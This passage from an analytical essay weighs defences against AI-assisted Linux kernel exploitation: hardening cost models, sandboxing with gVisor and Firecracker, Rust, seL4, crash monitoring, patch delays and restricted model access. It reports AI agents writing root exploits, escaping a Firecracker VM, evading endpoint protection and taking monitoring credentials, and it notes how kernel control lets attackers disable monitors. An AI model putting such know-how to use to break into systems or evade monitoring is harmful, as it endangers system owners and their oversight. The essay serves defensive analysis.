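A simple model shows how misleading the averages could be. Suppose a target has *S* exploitable flaws within reach, and each dollar spent uncovers the same fraction of those that remain. Spending *B* dollars then uncovers *n* = *S*(1−e^(−*B*/*k*)) flaws, where *k* is larger when flaws are harder to find or exploit. The next exploit costs about *k*/(*S*−*n*) dollars, which rises as fewer flaws remain.

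Nobody knows *S* for either target. Suppose it is 2,000 for the standard distribution and 30 for the hardened kernel, and choose each *k* to match OpenAI's results:

| | Standard, 2,000 flaws | Hardened, 30 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost in OpenAI's run | $1,280 | $1,568 |
| Cost of the next exploit | about $1,800 | about $3,000 |
| Exploits for $32,936 | 35 | 21 |
| Exploits for $1,213,430 | 948 | 30 |

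In this example, the hardened kernel has 98.5% fewer exploitable flaws, yet the average costs look similar. With the larger budget, the hardened kernel's average cost would rise to about $40,000, because most of the money would go toward looking for flaws that aren't there.

The published results are also consistent with a much less favourable assumption, that the hardened kernel had 1,000 exploitable flaws and the larger budget would be enough to find about 540 of them. A longer run on the same target could distinguish between these cases by showing how quickly new exploits became scarce.

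The kernelCTF programme gives only a rough clue to how many exploitable flaws remain. It had accepted 26 confirmed zero-day root exploits in 2026, and OpenAI's agents produced 21 exploits in under five days. The programme's participants may have left many flaws unfound, but some of the 21 may use flaws they had already reported, and OpenAI's adapted target may differ from Google's in ways that matter.

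The leak programs are another sign that hardening changed how the agents worked. On the hardened kernel, they wrote more than one leak program for every root exploit, compared with about one for every three root exploits on the standard distribution. They may have needed leaks more often to get past the hardened kernel's protections, but the totals alone aren't enough to confirm that.

The size of the supply matters much less to an attacker who needs only one exploit. OpenAI estimates that its 21 exploits would earn about $1.5 million if Google accepted them, more than 40 times what they cost. Someone with the same model and pipeline could probably obtain one for a few thousand dollars, so hardening at this level would not make exploits too expensive for a serious attacker.

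Hardening is more valuable when developers are also fixing flaws. In the example with 30 flaws, fixing the 21 that OpenAI found would leave nine, whereas fixing all 948 on the standard distribution would leave more than a thousand.

### Putting another boundary around the kernel

OpenAI warns that a limited account on a system without the latest fixes is "functionally equivalent to root access for a well-resourced threat actor". It recommends layers of isolation, including gVisor and Firecracker, so that an attacker who exploits one flaw doesn't gain access to everything on the machine.

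Ordinary containers share the kernel of the machine they run on, called the host. gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, puts a program between a container and the host's kernel. This program handles most system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host's kernel. Amazon's Firecracker runs each customer's program in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel controls the virtual machine, but still has to escape from it to reach the host or other customers.

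Programs that make many system calls run more slowly under gVisor, and some programs don't run at all because gVisor doesn't reproduce every feature of Linux. Firecracker avoids much of that incompatibility by running a real Linux kernel, but each virtual machine needs memory for its own kernel, and the host needs a processor that supports virtualization.

Copy Fail illustrates the benefit of isolating programs more strongly than ordinary containers do. Bugcrowd rated shared systems that run untrusted code in ordinary containers as the most exposed, and listed gVisor and Firecracker as unaffected. Both still depend on the host's kernel, but a program inside them could not reach the faulty code there. Bugcrowd's explanation that they have no shared host kernel is therefore a little too simple.

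In October 2026, a different flaw in the host's kernel did let an attacker out of a Firecracker virtual machine. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reports that Paulos Yibelo, of the security company pwn.ai, found it during a contest by the web-hosting company Vercel. The flaw was in Linux code that handles network traffic from virtual machines. Yibelo's team used GPT-5.6 Sol as the main model in its own research system and reports paying less than $700 for it.

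The demonstration ran code as root on the host, but Yibelo had run Firecracker as root and without its jailer, a companion program that takes away most of Firecracker's rights on the host. Production systems are supposed to use the jailer, and Amazon said its cloud services were not affected. It is uncertain how much the jailer would have helped, because the host's kernel enforces the jailer's limits and this attack could already read and write the host's memory.

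Operators of affected hosts had to install a new kernel and restart, and no change inside a virtual machine could solve the problem. SUSE and Ubuntu were still preparing some of their fixes at the end of October, about two weeks after the flaw became public.

The case also shows why two boundaries may be less than twice as hard to cross. If an attacker can practise against each boundary separately, the development costs add up rather than multiply. For example, if an exploit for the inner kernel cost $1,500 and an escape from the virtual machine cost $5,000 (both invented figures), the total would be $6,500. In many cloud services the customer already has root inside the virtual machine, so an attacker may need only the escape.

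An outer boundary gives more protection when it leaves so little code within reach that an attacker often has no usable flaw. This advantage remains even when attempts take little effort, although better models would probably get through more often.

### Rust in the Linux kernel

A memory-safe language prevents many flaws before anyone can look for them. Rust does this mainly through its compiler, which keeps track of what part of a program is responsible for each piece of memory. The compiler rejects code that might use memory after releasing it or change the same data from two places at once. It also adds checks that stop code from reading or writing past the end of an array.

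Linux has accepted some Rust code since version 6.1, at first as an experiment. In December 2025, the kernel's maintainers agreed that Rust was no longer experimental, according to LWN's *The (successful) end of the kernel Rust experiment* (2025). Miguel Ojeda, who leads the Rust work, proposed removing the old warning in his patch *rust: conclude the Rust experiment*. He notes that millions of Android devices already include Rust kernel support, though it doesn't yet work in every configuration.

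Rust is spreading fastest in drivers. The Linux kernel's Rust code grew fivefold in a year, according to daily.dev's *The state of the kernel Rust experiment*, and now includes a graphics driver and a version of Binder, the component through which Android apps communicate. The maintainer of the graphics subsystem said it was about a year away from refusing new drivers written in C, LWN reports. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior kernel maintainers, said that drivers written in Rust were proving safer than those in C, according to DevClass' *Rust boosted by permanent adoption for Linux kernel code*.

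The extra work falls mostly on developers, who have to learn a second language and maintain the connections between Rust and C. According to the Rust Project's *Rust for Linux*, the kernel's Rust code also relies on language features that are not yet stable. Rust code has to use sections marked "unsafe" when it deals directly with hardware or with C code. The compiler can't guarantee memory safety in those sections, so a person has to check them.

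Rust's growth from a small base won't remove many flaws soon. Suppose 10% of the code in reach were in Rust, and Rust prevented 90% of memory errors there. If memory errors are 70% of all flaws, the total would fall by only about 6%, from 948 to roughly 890 in OpenAI's case. Targeted use could remove more, because some drivers and subsystems are much more exposed than others.

Old code is the main obstacle to reducing kernel flaws with Rust. Przymus and colleagues estimated that the median kernel flaw goes unfixed for about 5.4 years. If that pattern continued and developers wrote all new kernel code in Rust from today, the existing C code would still yield about half the usual number of flaws five years from now.

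No published experiment seems to compare agents on Rust and C kernel code. But the benefit of Rust shouldn't depend much on how many agents an attacker has, since none of them can exploit a memory error that the compiler kept out of the kernel. They would have to look for logic errors and timing mistakes that Rust doesn't prevent, or search the unsafe Rust sections and the remaining C code for memory errors.

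### Kernels with a mathematical proof

Formal verification goes further than a memory-safe language. The best-known verified kernel is seL4, a microkernel, meaning it handles only a few basic tasks such as dividing up memory and passing messages. Drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. seL4 has around 10,000 lines of code, compared with more than 40 million in Linux.

In 2009, the developers of seL4 completed a computer-checked proof that its C code behaves as a mathematical specification describes. If the proof's assumptions hold, the verified code can't contain the memory errors that most kernel exploits depend on. Later proofs show that the specification keeps programs from changing or reading one another's data without permission, and that the compiled code matches the C code on some processors.

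The seL4 proof covers particular versions and configurations. It assumes that the hardware works as described and that some start-up and low-level code is correct. Devices that can write directly to memory must be trustworthy or restricted by other hardware, and the proof largely leaves out leaks of secrets through the timing of operations. Above all, it doesn't cover the programs running on top of seL4. A flaw in a file server could still expose every file the server can read, although it shouldn't give the attacker control of the kernel.

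This makes seL4 a strong defence for systems such as vehicles or industrial controllers, where designers can split the software into small parts and decide which parts may communicate. One of those parts can run Linux. An attacker who took over that copy of Linux would control everything in it, but would need a flaw in something the proof does not cover to get further.

Applying the same method to Linux is not realistic at present. The original proof took roughly 20 person-years. At that rate, the 2.8 million lines that OpenAI's agents selected would take about 5,600 person-years, before allowing for how often Linux changes. The proof also doesn't make the rest of a system safe, and capable agents would concentrate on the parts and assumptions it leaves out.

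### Detecting crashes and changes in privilege

Monitoring can cut an attack short, though it doesn't remove the underlying flaws. Security Arsenal, a security company, lists signs that often follow a kernel exploit. An ordinary program may start a command line with root rights, or new files may appear that run as root no matter who starts them. Repeated kernel crashes are another warning, especially on a machine that is normally stable.

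Security Arsenal calls such behaviour "highly observable", but it doesn't report how many attacks its rules catch or how many false alarms they raise. Automatic endpoint protection didn't stop GPT-6.2 Astra in any of its twelve runs on the Zero Energy range, though those attacks apparently used no kernel exploit.

An attacker can avoid most crashes on the target by practising elsewhere, as *Aftershock*'s agent did on a virtual phone. The median success rate there was 90%, and an exploit that reliable, used against a single machine, would usually work the first time and leave no failed attempts to notice. The worm's weaker model would have been easier to spot, because half of its attempts to exploit known Linux kernel flaws failed.

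Parallel attacks on live machines help the defender. If an attacker used a 90% reliable exploit against 50 machines in the same company, the chance of at least one failure would be about 99.5% (1−0.9^50). Not every failure crashes the kernel or sets off an alarm, but an attacker who targets the whole network is much more likely to be noticed than one who targets a single machine.

Monitoring software on the attacked machine depends on the kernel, so an attacker with kernel control can switch it off or delete its records. Sending records to another machine as they are written preserves the evidence from before the break-in, if the attacker can't reach that machine too. In the July incident that SecurityWeek describes, OpenAI's agents had already obtained credentials for the company's monitoring tool.

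Staff began stopping those runs more than five hours after the first alert, and a system that isolated suspicious machines automatically could have acted much sooner. But if each of a company's 1,000 machines raised one false alarm every 100 days, such a system would cut off ten healthy machines a day.

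## Faster repair and limits on access to capable models

Isolation and monitoring hold an attacker back while a flaw is open, but only a fix removes the flaw. Once developers publish a fix, attackers can use it to find the flaw, so any machine that hasn't installed the fix becomes easier to attack that same day.

Suppose that, after publication, an attacker needs *E* days to build an exploit and a machine's owner needs *D* days to install the fix. If *D* is larger than *E*, the exploit works on that machine for *D*−*E* days. With *E* = 20 and *D* = 30, the machine is exposed for 10 days, and agents that cut *E* to 1 day would raise that to 29. Further speed hardly helps the attacker, because even an instant exploit would add only one more day. Nearly all the exposure then comes from *D*, which defenders can shorten.

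Attackers took an average of 72 hours to exploit a flaw in 2025 and 24 hours in 2026, according to an adviser at the security firm Recorded Future cited in The Business Times' *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026). The average presumably covers only the small minority of flaws that somebody exploited.

Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) reports that Google found a group of agents on a server that an attacker had left exposed. The agents compared software before and after security patches to work out the flaw, then wrote an exploit and ran it. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, and Rediff mentions no kernel flaw. But the method suits Linux well, since *Aftershock*'s agent also started from public patches.

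### Where a fix waits

A kernel fix passes through several hands before it protects anybody, and for most of that time attackers can read it:

| Stage | Who acts | What causes delay | Can attackers see the fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Maintainers check the flaw | Duplicate and mistaken reports | No fix yet |
| Patch and review | Maintainers of that part of the kernel | Too few reviewers | Often |
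| Main version of Linux | Torvalds | The release schedule | Yes |
| Long-term versions | Maintainers of those versions | Older code may need a different patch | Yes |
| Distribution or phone kernel | Distribution makers, Google, phone makers | Testing and update schedules | Yes |
| The machine itself | Owner or administrator | Installing and restarting | Yes |

Some of the delay comes from the number of changes. The main version of Linux takes in more than 200 a day on average, according to Shehada and Qian, and someone downstream has to notice which ones fix serious vulnerabilities. On a server, the administrator usually has to restart the machine to load the new kernel, and may put that off because it interrupts work.

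Phones get fixes even more slowly. Fixes took a median of 181 days to get from Linux to Pixel phones, and part of that delay came before any phone maker was involved. The median delay at that stage was at least 71.4 days when Shehada and Qian included monthly versions of the Android kernel that still lacked a fix. They also found that 64.1% of Pixel software releases contained at least one of the flaws they studied that was already public on release day, so someone who installed every update on the first day would often have had a phone with a publicly known flaw.

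Faster work at the top of the table doesn't by itself help such a phone, because it turns zero-days into n-days sooner without reducing the time the phone goes without a patch.

### More reports than maintainers can handle

Google's threat analysts counted 5,045 newly disclosed vulnerabilities across all kinds of software in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). IlSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* reports Google's caution that automated assignment of CVE numbers can inflate these counts. Google cites the Linux kernel, which has had about 5,000 CVEs since January 2025 but no zero-day that Google has seen exploited.

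The number of serious flaws published each month has risen even more steeply. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation, counted flaws of high or critical severity published by 21 well-known organisations. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the monthly record was about 490. The monthly total reached about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. Epoch AI thinks better tools almost certainly explain some of the rise, but more people have also started looking for flaws.

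Google saw attacks on only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. But the number of exploited flaws rose from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). Exploited zero-days rose less, from 8 to 11 a month, though Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports a jump to 22 in August. Google suspects that most of the growth comes from n-days, perhaps because AI helps attackers analyse patches. However, The Business Times reports that the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws showed no rise by late July. So far, the evidence that people are finding more flaws is much stronger than the evidence that attackers are exploiting more of them.

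Maintainers receive all the new reports, and the kind of work these reports create has changed. The early, low-quality AI reports didn't worry Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman much, according to Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Linux Maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman Says AI Tools Now Useful, Finding Real Bugs*. They caused more trouble for a smaller project, cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. Daniel Stenberg of cURL stopped paying for reports because fewer than 5% of the AI-generated ones were valid, according to AI Beat's *Something happened a month ago, and the world switched* (2026).

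When the reports to Linux improved, duplicates became the problem. Torvalds complained in May that AI reports had made the security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", because different people were finding the same flaws with the same tools. Tux Machines' *Linus Torvalds says AI-powered bug hunters have made Linux security mailing list* (2026) quotes him as saying that developers spent all their time forwarding reports or explaining that somebody had already fixed the flaw. Similar models tend to find the same flaws, so ten people running copies of one model may send ten correct reports of one flaw, and a maintainer has to read all ten.

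The number of CVEs fixed in each kernel release has risen from roughly 500 to nearly 2,000, according to TechSpot (2026). Linux Stans' *Linux 7.4-rc2* reports an estimate by Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the networking code, that between a third and a half of the 648 networking patches for one release were low-priority fixes or clean-ups driven by AI. Google also suspended part of its reward programme for open-source software in October because it was receiving so many invalid reports, according to Clubic.

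Kernel developers have responded partly by dropping old hardware drivers that attract many security reports but have hardly any users, according to *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel* (Tom's Hardware). Dropping a driver removes its flaws permanently, but the few people who still own the hardware lose its driver.

On 8 November, Torvalds passed on a claim that fixes were arriving faster than new reports in BPF, the feature that lets users run small, checked programs inside the kernel. The claim came from Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains BPF. Torvalds thought most other areas of the kernel "haven't reached that point yet", according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm*. Neither man gave counts. Reports could also have slowed because people stopped sending them, and OpenAI still had many findings to submit.

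BPF may be ahead because AI review catches mistakes before they become bug reports. Linux Stans points out that one of BPF's developers had been using AI to review new patches for some time, which other maintainers could also do. Google engineers built a wider review system, Sashiko, on the same instructions, and it has completed roughly 191,000 reviews.

### What AI-written patches get wrong

In an announcement quoted by Digital Applied (2026), OpenAI says the bottleneck in security has moved from finding vulnerabilities to patching them. Its October pipeline therefore wrote a patch for each of the 948 flaws. According to TechRadar, the model received the relevant source code and instructions to check the patch without running it, follow the style of nearby code, and look for the same mistake elsewhere.

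In the first trials, OpenAI found that several patches risked slowing the kernel down or missed other variants of the flaw, Clubic reports. A patch that misses a variant can be worse than no patch, because anyone who reads it learns what mistake to look for in similar functions. Rerunning the original exploit wouldn't reveal the missed variant, since that exploit would fail as expected. Nor would it show whether the rest of the kernel still works properly.

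OpenAI then adjusted the process and now believes that AI-written patches can be correct and cover the variants "with human expert-guided iteration" (The Indian Express, 2026). This is a modest claim, since an expert who has to guide each patch through several versions still does a good part of the work. OpenAI hasn't published how many patches had faults.

Help Net Security reported that OpenAI had sent hundreds of reports and patches by early November, starting with the most serious flaws, as Linux developers had suggested. OpenAI has not said how many of the patches Linux accepted. Even if it had written all 61 fixes that were in Linux when its analysis ended, that would be only 6% of the 948.

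Outsiders will find it hard to measure how AI-written patches perform in general. In October, Linux developers dropped the tag that disclosed AI assistance, which only about one change in ten had carried. Nobody can now use the public record to compare later faults in AI-written patches with those in human-written ones.

Torvalds worries that even trivial fixes can add new bugs, because a "low chance is still not zero chance", as Kundu quotes him in *Linus Torvalds is fed up with AI-generated bug reports*. If each of 948 patches had a 2% chance (an invented figure) of adding a bug, about 19 would add one. That would be worthwhile if the patches removed 948 ways to become root, but maintainers would still have to find the 19 new bugs.

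Torvalds has since used AI for repairs. Phoronix's *Linus Torvalds "Did What I Preach", Used AI To Make Code Decipherable* reports that he received a fix for a small kernel library but found the code too obscure to follow. He used a language model to split it into readable pieces, then ran tests, which confirmed the reported bug and revealed three more, all dating from 2013. Torvalds could judge the model's output, but a flood of patches uses up the time of people who can do that.

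### Early access for defenders

AI companies try to give defenders a head start by letting them use the strongest models first. OpenAI's Daybreak programme includes GPT-5.5-Cyber and Codex Security, a tool that scans code and reviews recent changes, according to the security company Penligent.

Patch the Planet, which OpenAI started in June 2026 as part of Daybreak, provides software projects with engineers as well as models. Engineers from Trail of Bits agree with a project's maintainers on what help the maintainers want, then investigate flaws and write patches and tests. Projects also get credits for OpenAI's models and, under some conditions, Codex Security. The first participants included Python, the Go programming language and cURL. OpenAI says that by 22 June the engineers had found hundreds of security issues in 19 projects, and that the projects had accepted dozens of patches. The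 models also produced many false positives, so the number of engineers available to check findings limits how much the programme can do.

Anthropic's equivalent is Project Glasswing, which gave Cloudflare access to Mythos Preview for the searches of its own code. Epoch AI reports Anthropic's claim that the project has found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Most of the protection comes later, when users have installed the fixes.

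These programmes depend on withholding some capabilities from everyone else. OpenAI's ordinary models refuse most advanced requests, such as those for exploit chains, while its Cyber versions for vetted users carry them out. Anthropic delayed the wider release of Mythos over worries about misuse, according to a Fortune report on beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*.

The case for restricting access rests on how suddenly a capability can appear. When Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 try to exploit flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment. If a company released such a model to everyone at once, attackers and defenders would get it on the same day. An attacker would need one exploitable flaw and perhaps a day's work, while defenders would have to find the flaws,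 get patches through review and wait for millions of people to install them.

A head start for defenders can work when fixes reach users quickly. During safety tests in 2026, OpenAI found a flaw in Firefox using GPT-5.5, and Mozilla fixed it two days before the Pwn2Own contest in Berlin. According to OpenAI, five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox withdrew. Several had probably prepared attacks that used the same flaw. Browsers update themselves, though, and few kernel fixes reach users that fast.

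### How long the head start lasts

Limiting access to capable models helps least against n-days, because an attacker who starts from a published fix can often use a weaker model. *Aftershock* used only publicly available models. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects less capable models may be able to write exploits for publicly known flaws within a few years.

A company also has no control over a model that people run on their own computers. The patch-reading system that Google found used several such models. TechSpot reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, helped find more than 1,000 critical flaws in major open-source projects, including Linux.

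The UK AI Security Institute puts the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. If that gap holds for kernels, defenders with access to a restricted model have roughly 120 to 210 days before attackers can download a similar one. At the pace measured on Pixel phones, delivering a fix would take most or all of that time, even if defenders found and fixed the flaw on the first day.

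The lag on kernel exploits could be longer or shorter, because the institute measured cyber tasks in general and kernel exploitation seems to be among the last skills that models acquire. In May, the open-weight GLM-5.1 solved none of ExploitGym's kernel cases, but two of the closed models also solved none.

Restricting access also hinders defenders. Researchers such as Heelan, Manizada and Lee found kernel flaws without belonging to an AI company or a large software firm. Vetting can admit people like them, but it takes time and may exclude those without a recognised employer. A small project without an invitation to an access programme would have to defend itself with a filtered model against attackers using open-weight models.

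Still, a few months help if defenders use them to fix the most important flaws on machines that update quickly. They help much less for someone whose phone is six months behind on updates.

### Who gains in the long run

One view is that defenders will eventually win, because a kernel has a finite number of flaws, a fix removes a flaw for everyone who installs it, and AI makes flaws easier to find and fix. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (2026), Francis deSouza of Google Cloud expects models to become part of how people write software, which would make code "more difficult to exploit than ever". deSouza sees danger in the transition, when attackers have the models but defenders haven't yet repaired the old code.

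There are some early signs of this. The developers of Chrome's JavaScript engine fixed three flaws reported by OpenAI only a few days after the flaws appeared, whereas the median kernel flaw has lasted more than five years. Companies with their own models can also do most of the searching. Google's own staff reported 401 of the 433 flaws that the company fixed in one Chrome update in July, according to The Business Times.

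The opposite view is that new flaws keep appearing and many machines never get the fixes. Linux Stans reports that Linux took in 19,671 changes at the start of work on version 7.4, compared with 16,267 for the version before. Some of those changes are fixes, but any of them can contain new mistakes. A stronger model may also find flaws that its predecessor missed. And manufacturers stop updating phones, routers and cameras that people still use.

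A simple model shows how both views could be right about different machines. Suppose developers add *a* exploitable flaws to the kernel each month, and find and fix a fraction *r* of those present. The number of flaws settles at *S* = *a*/*r*, where as many leave as arrive. A device that runs the kernel of *d* months ago still has all *S* flaws from that time, and *S*(1−(1−*r*)^*d*) of them are now public. Take *a* = 10, and let AI raise *r* from 1% to 10% (all invented figures):

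| | Flaws on the device | Public, if fixes take six months | Public, if fixes take one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 59 | 10 |
| At the worst point after the change | 1,000 | 469 | 100 |
| Long afterwards | 100 | 47 | 10 |

Everyone is eventually better off, with a tenth as many flaws. But during the transition, the slow device has eight times as many public flaws as before, because developers reveal old flaws much faster than its owner receives the fixes. Prompt updates make that peak much lower but don't prevent it. A device that never gets another update keeps all 1,000 flaws, and about 977 of them would be public after three years at the faster rate.

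The model assumes that AI doesn't increase *a*. If people use agents to write ten times as much code with the same density of flaws, *S* returns to 1,000 and the long-run gain disappears. The model also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, so the hardest ones to find would probably take longer to remove than the table shows.

To decide between the two views, OpenAI could repeat its October search on a later kernel with the same model, budget and settings. If the agents found far fewer than 948 flaws, mostly in recent code, that would suggest the supply of old flaws is running out. Repeating the search with a newer model would then show how many flaws the first model had missed.

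Two independent searches of the same code would also help, because their overlap can be used to estimate the total number of flaws. If one search finds *n*₁ flaws, another finds *n*₂ and they have *m* in common, the total is about *n*₁*n*₂/*m*. For example, if another team found 500 exploitable flaws and 250 were among OpenAI's 948, the estimate would be about 1,900. Since models tend to find and miss the same flaws, the overlap would be larger than if the searches were truly independent, and the true total would probably be higher than the estimate.

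The number of new exploitable flaws per thousand changes would show whether *a* is rising, and developers could learn whether AI is responsible if they resumed recording its use. For updates, it would be useful to know what share of all working devices, including those their makers no longer support, have installed a given fix after 30, 90 and 365 days. Shehada and Qian measured when fixes became available for a few Pixel models, but nobody seems to have published the same figures for everything else that runs Linux.
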